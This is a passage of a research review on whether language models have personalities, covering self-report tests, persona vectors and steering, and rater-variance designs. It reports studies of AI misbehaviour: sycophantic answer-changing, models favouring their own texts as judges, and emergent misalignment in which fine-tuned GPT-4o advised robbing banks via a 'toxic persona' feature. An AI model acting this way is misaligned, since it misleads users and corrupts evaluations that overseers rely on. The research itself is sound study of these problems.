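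The observed correlation of .67 is weaker evidence than it looks that the tests measure something that guides behaviour, because the same instruction shaped both the test answers and the posts. As in Contreras's check for a shared attribute, two scores that have only the instruction in common should correlate at the product of their separate correlations with it. For the posts, the average correlation with the requested level ranged from .68 to .82 across the four models. If the figure for the test scores was .80, the expected correlation is between .54 and .66, or higher if that figure was higher. The comparison is rough, because the published correlations come from different subsets of the prompts, but the instruction alone could produce nearly all of the observed correlation.

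The study therefore shows that some models can consistently portray a requested personality, both in questionnaire answers and in written text. This ability is a real property of those models, and most of the base models lacked it. It is weaker evidence about any model's own traits. Serapio-García describes the results in similarly modest terms in St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, where he speaks of how models "mimic personality".

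### Steady self-reports and unrelated conduct

*The Personality Illusion* instead tested models without an assigned character and compared their answers with their behavior. It covered six small base models, their instruction-trained versions, and six larger instruction-trained models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three neutral prompts and three randomness settings.

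On self-report questionnaires, the instruction-trained models scored as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base models. Their answers also varied less from one run to the next for self-regulation, a measure of self-control, and for every Big Five trait except agreeableness. Judged by the questionnaires alone, these models seemed to have acquired settled personalities.

The 12 instruction-trained models then did tasks adapted from psychology:

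- **Risk-taking:** the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earned points and bad ones lost them.
- **Stereotyping:** it paired names associated with different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty:** it answered factual questions, stated its confidence, and stated it again on review. This gave two measures, one of overconfidence and one of inconsistency.
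- **Sycophancy:** it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

Only about 24% of the associations between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, and chance would give 50%. Larger models did somewhat better, matching the predicted direction in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the last figure was clearly above chance.

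Assigning a personality changed models' self-reports far more than their behavior. The researchers told models to be agreeable, then tested how well each measure indicated whether a model had been given that instruction. In one comparison, the coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy. Across three wordings of the instruction, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, so at least one wording had a detectable effect. Telling models to show self-control raised self-reported self-regulation (2.2 to 2.9) but had no significant effect on the card game (−0.14 to 0.20).

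These results are strong evidence against using a model's self-description to predict its behaviour, and they agree with Contreras's comparison of self-reports and human ratings. They are weaker evidence against the thin claim, because a model could be reliably sycophantic even if sycophancy and agreeableness are unrelated in models. Checking whether traits and behaviour are related in the same direction as in humans tests whether a model's tendencies are organised like a person's, which is part of the thick claim.

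The statistics for individual models are also less able to detect a link between self-report and behaviour when a model's answers are steadier. They relate differences in self-report to differences in behaviour across repeated runs of the same model, and a perfectly stable trait does not differ across runs. If a model always called itself cautious and always turned over three cards, the analysis would find no association.

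The choice of task matters too. An agreeable person is kind and considerate, but she need not change her mind about a moral dilemma. Users in Zou and colleagues' experiment easily noticed which chatbots had been told to be agreeable, so such instructions do change some behavior. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that such instructions affect how models perform on tests of ability and safety.

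### Traits read from choices

If models' self-descriptions are unreliable, researchers can instead look at what models choose. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, treat personality as an enduring pattern of behaviour and make no claim about an inner mechanism. They had GPT-4 expand 71 items from two human questionnaires into 1,600 more specific descriptions, then placed each in five situations, for a total of 8,000 questions.

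One question about extraversion describes someone who walks to clear their head but has invited friends along, making the walks social instead of peaceful. The model can choose from four recommendations, two that suit a person high in extraversion, such as a mindfulness class with a new friend, and two that suit a person low in it, such as solitary walks. Two psychologists identified the intended level, high or low, for 97.5% of a sample of 200 options. In free-form answers, models refused 3% of the scenarios for Big Five traits, compared with about half the items in the human questionnaires.

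Scores differed between models, and GPT-4, for example, was significantly more agreeable than GPT-3.5. Training to make models better assistants raised agreeableness and conscientiousness but lowered extraversion and openness. In *The Personality Illusion*, by contrast, instruction-trained models called themselves more open. The results may conflict because the two studies used largely different models, but models could also have learned to describe themselves as adventurous while giving conventional advice.

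Individual choices depended heavily on the situation. If a model tossed a coin each time, its five answers to the same description would split three to two in 62.5% of cases and be unanimous in about 6%. For agreeableness, the figures were 51.9% and 11.7%, only a little more consistent than coin tosses. For narcissism, 61.2% were unanimous. A weak tendency can still produce a reliable average over the roughly 1,000 questions for each trait. This supports the thin claim, but for some traits the tendency is too weak to predict a single decision.

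The questions also ask for advice, and giving advice, such as recommending solitary walks, is not the same as acting on it. A model could recommend caution to others but gamble with the savings it manages.

### Finding a trait inside a model

Researchers can also look for the source of a tendency inside the model. As a model reads and writes, each of its layers represents every piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, in work from Anthropic's research programme, introduced "persona vectors", which are directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. The method has five steps:

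1. Describe the trait in words, and write some instructions that call for it and others that call for its opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have a judging model score the answers, and keep only those that clearly show the trait or clearly lack it.
4. Average the activations at one layer over each set of answers.
5. Subtract one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector.

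With $\bar{h}_+$ for the average when the trait is present and $\bar{h}_-$ for the average when it is absent, the vector is

$$v = \bar{h}_+ - \bar{h}_-$$

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that they averaged (5, 2) in generous answers and (1, 3) in selfish ones. The vector would be (4, −1). To measure generosity in a new reply with activations $h$, researchers multiply the matching numbers and add the results. A reply at (2, 2) scores 4 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 6, between the generous average of 18 and the selfish average of 1. To make the model more generous, they add a multiple of the vector while it writes:

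$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, (2, 2) becomes (4, 1.5). In this method, called steering, the instructions stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the change inside the model.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used the method to test whether a vector affects decisions as well as words. They built a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, from answers to 50 moral dilemmas. The model then played games for imaginary money. In the Dictator Game, where one player divides $100 and the other has no say, the model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it.

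Steering towards selfishness worked less well, and when it was strong, it increased some offers. In this model, selfishness may therefore be something other than a lack of altruism.

Steering also affected the model's words and actions differently, so a judge who read only its explanations would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its behaviour. In a game about making amends for a loss, the strongest steering tripled the judging model's rating of altruism but raised the payment by only half. A vector for forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving towards a partner who had betrayed it, but also made it entrust the partner with less money. At high settings, it wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent about $30 as a careful first step.

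The game results are better evidence than the social media posts, because the researchers changed the model's internal activity without telling it how to behave. But they derived the steering vector from answers the model gave when instructed to be altruistic or selfish. Steering shows that the model has an internal representation of altruism that can affect its choices, but the $15 it gave without steering better indicates how altruistic it already was.

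In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) distinguish these two things for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait "natural" if the model already shows it strongly and steering adds little, "steerable" if the model shows less of it until steered, and "intractable" if steering fails to bring it out. When the models replied to someone seeking psychological help, the same six of 17 traits were natural in both, including empathy and epistemic humility. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the 17 desirable, including all six. All nine traits for carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models.

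Of 19 more general traits, three were natural in Qwen3-8B and seven in gpt-oss-20b, which also resisted more of the attempts to change it. The thin claim predicts this kind of difference between models. However, gpt-oss-20b was also the judging model that produced the scores, so it rated its own replies. Like the ratings in Contreras's study, these scores are observer ratings, and they need checking against something like the dollar amounts in the games.

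### Asking a model about its state

Internal measurements also allow a direct test of self-reports. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tracked four states in eight models over 100 conversations each, using the models' activations to estimate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were. The model also rated the state from 0 to 9 after each reply.

The ratings were only weakly related to the model's internal state before the question. Even in the cases with a significant positive association, the internal measure explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings. The same measure, taken after the question as the model began to answer, explained 13.6%. The question moved the internal measure by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far.

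Avis and colleagues suspected that a questionnaire could create the brand personality it was meant to measure. In these models, asking about a state changes it, at least temporarily. The study concerned passing states, and a lasting trait might be harder to disturb, but the result is a good reason to measure a model's tendencies without asking it about them. According to *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), other work has found that personality scores also change with the wording and order of the items and with the earlier conversation.

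### Predicting what training will do

The friends' ratings in the longevity study predicted how long people lived, and internal measurements of a model can pass a similar test if they predict how the model will behave after further training.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples of bad advice in one area, such as car maintenance, and then asked it about other topics. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice had no such effect.

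The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, only by rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains no description of a villain, so the researchers suggest that the training drew on a representation the model already had. The model sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

The team found that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the training, picked 1,000 that had become more active, and steered the model with each. They named one of the ten features with the strongest effect on harmful behaviour the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the retrained models better behaved. In some cases,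 the feature revealed that a course of training would produce harmful behaviour before tests of the model's replies did.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Turning up a single feature produced harmful replies up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

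This is the best evidence for the thin claim, because an internal measurement predicted conduct that no rater had yet seen, which observers' impressions alone cannot explain. It is poor evidence for the thick claim. Few people would start robbing banks after studying a bad car manual, and about 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the effect in a model trained on insecure code. But retraining changes the model itself, so the ease of the change does not show that a model left alone is unstable.

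The directions can last through a great deal of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors from successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of its initial training and could still steer the finished assistant. The earliest vectors were only partly formed, with a similarity of about .3 to the final ones (1 would mean the same direction), and humour had barely emerged even by the end.

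The early versions could not follow instructions, so the researchers had them continue stories about a character called Alex, who was, for instance, cruel or flattering. A direction taken from these stories later changed how the assistant itself behaved. The model apparently uses much the same representation for a trait in a character as for that trait in its own replies. A novelist who understands cruelty well enough to write a cruel character does not usually become crueller, but knowing about a trait and having it may be less separate in a model than in a person.

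### How human the tendencies are

Human traits are broad, so an extravert talks more at parties, at work and on the phone. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for equally broad directions in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters and found the directions that best predicted the scores. These directions measured the traits well and cleanly separated adjectives from opposite ends of each trait.

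The Big Five vectors were much less effective at changing behaviour. Steering towards extraversion changed which statements the model picked from a list to describe itself, but had little visible effect on its free writing. When the prompt described a character, steering no longer affected even these choices. Frising and Balcells suggest that a Big Five trait may average together too many different things. The narrower vector for altruism did change decisions, so models' tendencies may be organised in smaller units than the Big Five.

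The evidence on how those units relate to one another is mixed. Frising and Balcells found nearly independent directions for the five traits, whereas *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work that found them to be related. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of .60 between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless", and steering with the "nervous" vector also affected carelessness, to a smaller extent. A link of this kind may help explain why people found Zhang and colleagues' neurotic robot less conscientious, although that robot used a different model. If so, the raters were noticing a link in the model's behaviour as well as applying their own beliefs about which traits go together.

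The thick claim also requires the traits to belong to one continuing individual. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. The activations varied most along a direction from fantastical characters to professional ones, which was nearly the same in all three models. When a model had no assigned role, its activations lay close to the professional end. Gemma's default was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, and Llama's to traits such as patient and diplomatic. So a model does have a usual character when nobody assigns it one.

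Models do not always keep to their default assistant character. In simulated conversations about coding or writing, they stayed near it, but they moved steadily away from it with users who were in emotional distress or who pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell relative to that default. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character.

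A change of manner does not count against the thick claim, since people change theirs too, but a change of biography is harder to reconcile with it. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B the role of an economist and asked where it came from. It replied that a laboratory in China had developed it. After they steered it away from its default, it said it was born in São Paulo.

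## Tests that could decide between the views

Few studies both examine or alter a model's internal activity and ask people what the model is like. Evidence about traits and evidence about impressions therefore come mostly from separate experiments, and a defender of either view can accept both. An experiment can decide between the views only if it could produce a result that at least one of them rules out.

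The modest view, that a model's personality is the impression it makes, rules out almost nothing. The stronger view, that nothing stable in the model corresponds to the ratings, is easier to test against the thin claim and the relational view.

| Question | Prediction if personality is only attributed | Prediction if the model possesses traits | Prediction of the relational view |
|---|---|---|---|
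| Do ratings follow the target or the rater? | The rater, or superficial features of the target | Partly the target, on new topics too | Particular pairings of the two |
| Do they survive without a personification instruction and with a "does not apply" option? | Not if the questionnaire creates them | Yes, for traits the model shows | Yes, among people who know the model well |
| Do they change when the same text carries another model's name? | Yes, a great deal | Only a little | Mainly in live conversation, where the name affects how people treat the model |
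| Do they predict behaviour the raters never saw? | No | Yes | Mainly behaviour towards the same rater |
| Does changing the model's internals change them as expected? | Only through its style | Yes, along with its conduct | Yes, but differently with different users |

### Whether ratings follow the target or the rater

The test is to have the same people rate the same models at least twice, then divide the variance in ratings among model, rater, rater-model pairing and error. No published study seems to have done this with people's ratings of language models' personality, but several have measured some of these components.

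In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 150 people rated models from three providers on seven measures, and no difference between providers remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The measures had an average correlation of .78 with one another, which suggests that they captured general liking more than a profile of traits. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that ratings of chatbots varied substantially across demographic groups, though some of that variation may come from how people use a scale. Lavan and Sutherland treat only the target-by-rater effect as evidence of personal taste, because someone who gives every voice a high score may simply tend to use the high end of the scale.

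*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) separates the effect of the rater from the effect of changes in the target, although it studied only one agent. Reviewers scored recordings of the agent at work. Changes in the agent from one fortnight to the next explained 1.4% of the variance in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised the explained share to 16.2%. Reviewers disagreed about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all about events, such as whether the video froze. Most personality items concern matters of degree, so we should expect large rater effects for them.

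Models can differ even more as raters. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes a study in which models scored interviews for symptoms of depression. Stable differences between the people interviewed accounted for 10.5% of the variance in scores, and the choice of rating model for 30.0%. Yet scores averaged over 330 combinations of model, wording and other settings explained 53% of the variance in the people's own answers to a standard questionnaire. So a small target effect in single ratings can still reflect a real difference between targets.

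*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full design with language models as targets. One model played the user, the target replied, and a judging model scored the conversation for safety. The target's share of the variance was .52, compared with .28 for the model playing the user and .25 for the judge. (Each share leaves out the variance due to the other two, so they can add up to more than 1.) The scores depended more on the target than on the rater, as the thin claim predicts. But changing the model that played the user also changed the gaps between targets, which is the kind of effect the relational view predicts. The scores concerned safety, and it is uncertain whether the variance in people's ratings of personality would divide in the same way.

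### Rocks and models compared

Published numbers allow a rough comparison between people's ratings of language models and of rocks. Contreras reports reliabilities from .31 to .62 for the human ratings, with a median of 37 ratings per model. For the lowest and highest of these, the formula for the share of target variance in a single rating, $\rho$ (the Spearman-Brown formula), gives

$$\frac{.31}{37 - 36 \times .31} = \frac{.31}{25.84} \approx .012, \qquad \frac{.62}{37 - 36 \times .62} = \frac{.62}{14.68} \approx .042$$

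At these shares of about 1% to 4%, the number of ratings per model needed for a reliability of .80 is

$$m = \frac{.80\,(1-\rho)}{.20\,\rho} = \frac{4\,(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

This comes to about 90 ratings per model for guardedness, the most reliable factor, and about 330 for deference and verbosity, the least reliable.

For Avis and colleagues' sincerity scores for rocks, the share was about 24% (0.21 / 0.86), so 12 or 13 students would be enough for a reliability of .80.

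People agreed far more about which rock was sincere than about which model was guarded, but this does not mean that rocks have more personality than language models. The level of agreement among raters cannot by itself show whether a target has a trait.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. The 24% is a very rough estimate because it comes from only three rocks, which were chosen to look different. Even a random sample of three would give a 95% interval from about 8% to over 90%. Also, the ratings of each model covered 7 to 19 different replies, while the ratings of each rock covered a single photograph.

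Some of the gap also comes from the questionnaires. Each sincerity score averages 11 words, which removes some error, while Contreras's raters judged each factor with a single statement. For the single word "honest", the rocks' share is about 15% by the same calculation. That figure is fairer to compare with the models' 1% to 4%, and it is still several times larger.

### What the questionnaire contributes

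To find out how much of a rating comes from the questionnaire, researchers could divide raters into four groups. Two groups would be told to imagine each model as a person before rating it, and two would not. Within each pair, one group would have to rate every trait and the other could tick "does not apply". If the models' profiles differed only in the group that was told to imagine a person and had to rate every trait, the questionnaire would probably have created the differences.

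Users ticked only 9% of the traits for brands when they could choose freely, which suggests that the questionnaire has a large effect on brand ratings. A low rate for language models would not be enough to decide between the views. If most people ticked "does not apply" for "glamorous" but still agreed about which models were cautious, the remaining ratings would become more credible.

Contreras's study is a partial test. His raters judged statements about a reply they had just read, which takes less imagination than picturing soup as a person. They seldom chose "neither agree nor disagree" (between 5% and 13% of answers, depending on the factor), and leaving these answers out did not change the pattern of results. But raters could not mark a statement as not applicable, and someone with no opinion about whether a recipe was "guarded" may well have disagreed with the statement.

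Free description is a less structured alternative to a questionnaire. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), people played games with several artificial agents and could later describe them in their own words. They did so for 82.2% of the agents. People can evidently form an impression of a program without being given a list of adjectives, although the researchers still asked for their impressions.

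Making raters choose a single answer can also hide what they think when several seem right. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes three sources of variation in human ratings: different readings of the task, lapses of attention, and being forced to choose between reasonable answers. Asking raters to mark every answer they would accept would help separate the third source from real disagreement about a model's character.

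### The same text under another name

In a label-swap experiment, people rate the same text under different names. Suppose they rate model A's reply for caution at 4.0 under A's name and 3.4 under B's, and model B's reply at 3.2 under A's name and 2.6 under B's. The text then changes the rating by 0.8 and the name changes it by 0.6. If personality were only a matter of reputation, nearly all the difference would come from the name.

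No published study seems to have done this with human raters, real model names and ratings of personality. The nearest experiments with people changed other kinds of label:

- **Human or AI:** In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people chose between texts that a human or a model had rephrased. They preferred the model's text 51.2% of the time without labels and 68.4% of the time when it carried the label "Human Generated".
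- **Nationality:** Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 Americans debate a chatbot introduced as either American ("DiscoveryAI") or Chinese ("ZhengheAI"). Before the conversation, people put less humanlike trust in the Chinese one. The label did not affect how much they trusted it to function well, or how far it changed their minds.
- **Disclosure:** For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI. Almost 98% of them remembered the label afterwards, but any effect on the chatbot's rated warmth was smaller than 5.2 points out of 100.
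- **Warnings:** *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports the result in its title. The 2,610 participants all used the same version of GPT-4o, and only the banner above the chat differed.

The results suggest that a label matters most when people have little other information. People judging two similar texts have few other reasons to prefer one, while people who have talked to a chatbot can draw on the conversation. If the same holds for personality, a model's name should affect ratings based on one short reply more than ratings from regular users. But "Claude" and "Gemini" bring to mind products that many people have used, so they could have a larger effect than an invented name.

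Studies that use models as raters have used the models' real names. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini preferred its own texts 45.3% of the time when they had no label, 11.3% when they were labelled with its own name and 51.4% when they were labelled with Claude's. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) instead changed what the rater was told about itself. A ChatGPT model rated a GPT-powered chatbot as safer than a Claude-powered one (4.61 against 4.36), but rated the Claude-powered one as safer (4.66 against 4.50) after the researchers gave the rater a false identity.

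*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found a smaller effect. Models rated an answer's reliability only 0.10 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the prompt attributed it to them rather than to another assistant. The method may partly explain the difference, since a slight preference can decide a choice between two similar texts but changes a rating very little. Researchers who use models as judges should still remove the names first. They may also need to check the filenames, since in preliminary results from *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a model gave lower scores to documents whose filenames attributed them to a language model.

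The thin claim is compatible with a large effect of names on people's ratings. Someone who has used a model for a year may judge it more accurately from its name than from a single reply. A rating based on the model's reputation could reflect prejudice or knowledge, and only the model's later behaviour can show which.

### Behaviour the raters never saw

No one has yet put human ratings of a model's personality through a test as demanding as the one the friends' ratings passed in the longevity study.

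Contreras's data contain a modest version of the test. Human raters saw only 300 of the 2,500 replies, while the judging models scored all of them. The table shows how the human ratings correlate, across the 25 models, with the judging models' scores for the same 300 replies and for all 2,500.

| Factor | Same 300 replies | All 2,500 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | .78 | .63 |
| Responsiveness | .62 | .59 |
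| Boldness | .57 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .53 | .53 |
| Deference | .38 | .25 |

The correlations fall surprisingly little. If people had noticed only chance features of particular replies, their ratings should have correlated much less with scores based mostly on other replies. This favours the thin claim. However, the other replies answered the same 20 requests, and a model that gives a guarded answer to a medical question today will probably give a guarded answer to the same question tomorrow. A stricter test would use new requests and an outcome that does not depend on another rater's opinion.

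Choosing that outcome is difficult. Contreras also counted phrases that usually signal a refusal, and models that used more of them got lower human ratings for guardedness (−.42). He concluded that the count was measuring polite deflections and did not interpret it further. A better outcome would be what a model does with money, files or permissions.

The games in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* had concrete outcomes of this kind. How much weight the agents gave other players' rewards explained about 48% of the variance in their rated warmth, leaving out stable differences between raters ($F$ = 1006.8 on 1 and 1,108 degrees of freedom, so 1006.8 / 2114.8). The ratings also improved predictions of which agents people preferred. But a preference is a fact about the rater, and the researchers would have learned more about whether the agents had the rated traits by predicting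 how each agent played in a different game.

### Changes inside the model

If a rating reflects something inside a model, changing that thing should change the rating as predicted. Sun and Zhang provide a useful template because they used the same replies to measure the strength of the trait's direction in the activations, the judging model's scores, and the choices in the games. Without the choices, a researcher could mistake a change in tone for a change in behavior.

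*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes such a case. Steering towards warmth changed a model's tone but did not consistently produce the commitments to help others by which the paper measures agreeableness. We would expect this if "warm" described only a style. The model was probably also very agreeable to begin with, which would have left little room for improvement.

Steering can also change more than the researchers intended. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), turning up a Llama model's tendency to seek a relationship with the user steadily raised automated ratings of that tendency, so the ratings were sensitive to the internal change. Each step had about three times the effect of an equivalent change in GPT-4o's written instructions. But sycophancy also rose from 36.9% to 88.6% over the full range of settings,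 so the vector evidently did not isolate one trait.

*Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting a single internal value in a small Qwen model changed how warm or distant its replies seemed. The adjustment had more effect when the model was playing a character than when it was doing ordinary assistant tasks. This result fits the relational view, but it also fits the thin claim, because a person's temper also shows more in some situations than in others.

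Gautam and colleagues report the clearest match between an internal change and a rating. They compared ordinary models with versions from whose activations they had removed the tendency to refuse requests. With the more reliable raters, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary version had at least an 89% chance of scoring safer than a run of the altered one. This is strong evidence that the ratings responded to the change, but weaker evidence about personality, because a safety score measures much the same behaviour that the change removed.

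In a better test, people would rate everyday replies from both versions without knowing which was which, and researchers would then check whether the versions also behave differently on tasks the raters did not see. If steering changed the ratings but not the behavior on those tasks, the raters would have been responding to style.

### A study that combines the tests

A single experiment could answer most of these questions. In it, 25 models would each reply to 40 everyday requests, and people would rate the replies for a few traits such as caution and warmth. Some people would see a reply under the model's real name, some under another model's name and some under no name. Half of each group would first imagine the writer as a person, and half could tick "does not apply". A few of the models would be steered versions of others.

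Some raters would judge the same replies twice, to separate lasting reactions from error. This is feasible on a large scale, as *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* shows. It analyses ratings by 11,481 people, each of whom rated 120 faces twice on one trait.

The study also needs a target with no plausible personality, such as a program that looks up tide times and prints them in a fixed sentence. The program should have no name or greeting, because either could suggest a personality. Avis and colleagues set aside an earlier study of pet rocks for much the same reason, since people had decorated the rocks before rating them. If raters gave the tide program as distinct a profile as the models, distinct profiles would be poor evidence that the models have personalities.

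A second control would mix replies from the 25 models, picking one at random for each request, and present them all as the work of a single model. Raters might describe this composite confidently, but any distinctive character they found in it would have to come from chance, the name or the questionnaire.

The number of requests matters as much as the number of raters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to estimate the contribution of each with generalizability theory, which extends the five-part equation to several sources of error at once. If every rater judges every model's reply to every request, the reliability of a model's average rating is roughly

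$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_t}{\sigma^2_t + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{tp}}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{tr}}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_p n_r}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_t$ is the target variance, $\sigma^2_{tp}$ is the variance from models responding differently to particular requests, $\sigma^2_{tr}$ is the variance from raters responding differently to particular models, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the remaining error variance. There are $n_p$ requests and $n_r$ raters. If the four variances are 0.04, 0.20, 0.10 and 1.00, the reliability is .43 with 100 raters and 4 requests and .70 with 10 raters and 40 requests, although each model gets 400 ratings in both cases.

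Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At 330 ratings per model, the 25 models would need 8,250 ratings. Contreras paid people $2.50 to rate six replies. At that rate, the ratings would cost about $3,400 before fees, or about $10,300 with three versions of the name. Splitting the raters further would cost more, but the study would still be affordable.

Before collecting any ratings, the researchers would set aside some tasks with countable outcomes, such as how much imaginary money a model risks or whether it mentions a fee the customer did not ask about. They would then test whether ratings of unnamed replies predict those outcomes better than simple features such as reply length do. Next, they would collect ratings with the models' real names shown. If a model's reputation is accurate, these ratings should predict the outcomes better than the ratings without names.

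Testing the relational view requires a further stage, because a fixed reply gives the rater no chance to influence the model. Each person would talk to several of the models, rate them, and later do a different task with the same ones. The view would gain support if a person's own ratings predicted a model's later behavior with that person more accurately than the average of everyone else's ratings did.
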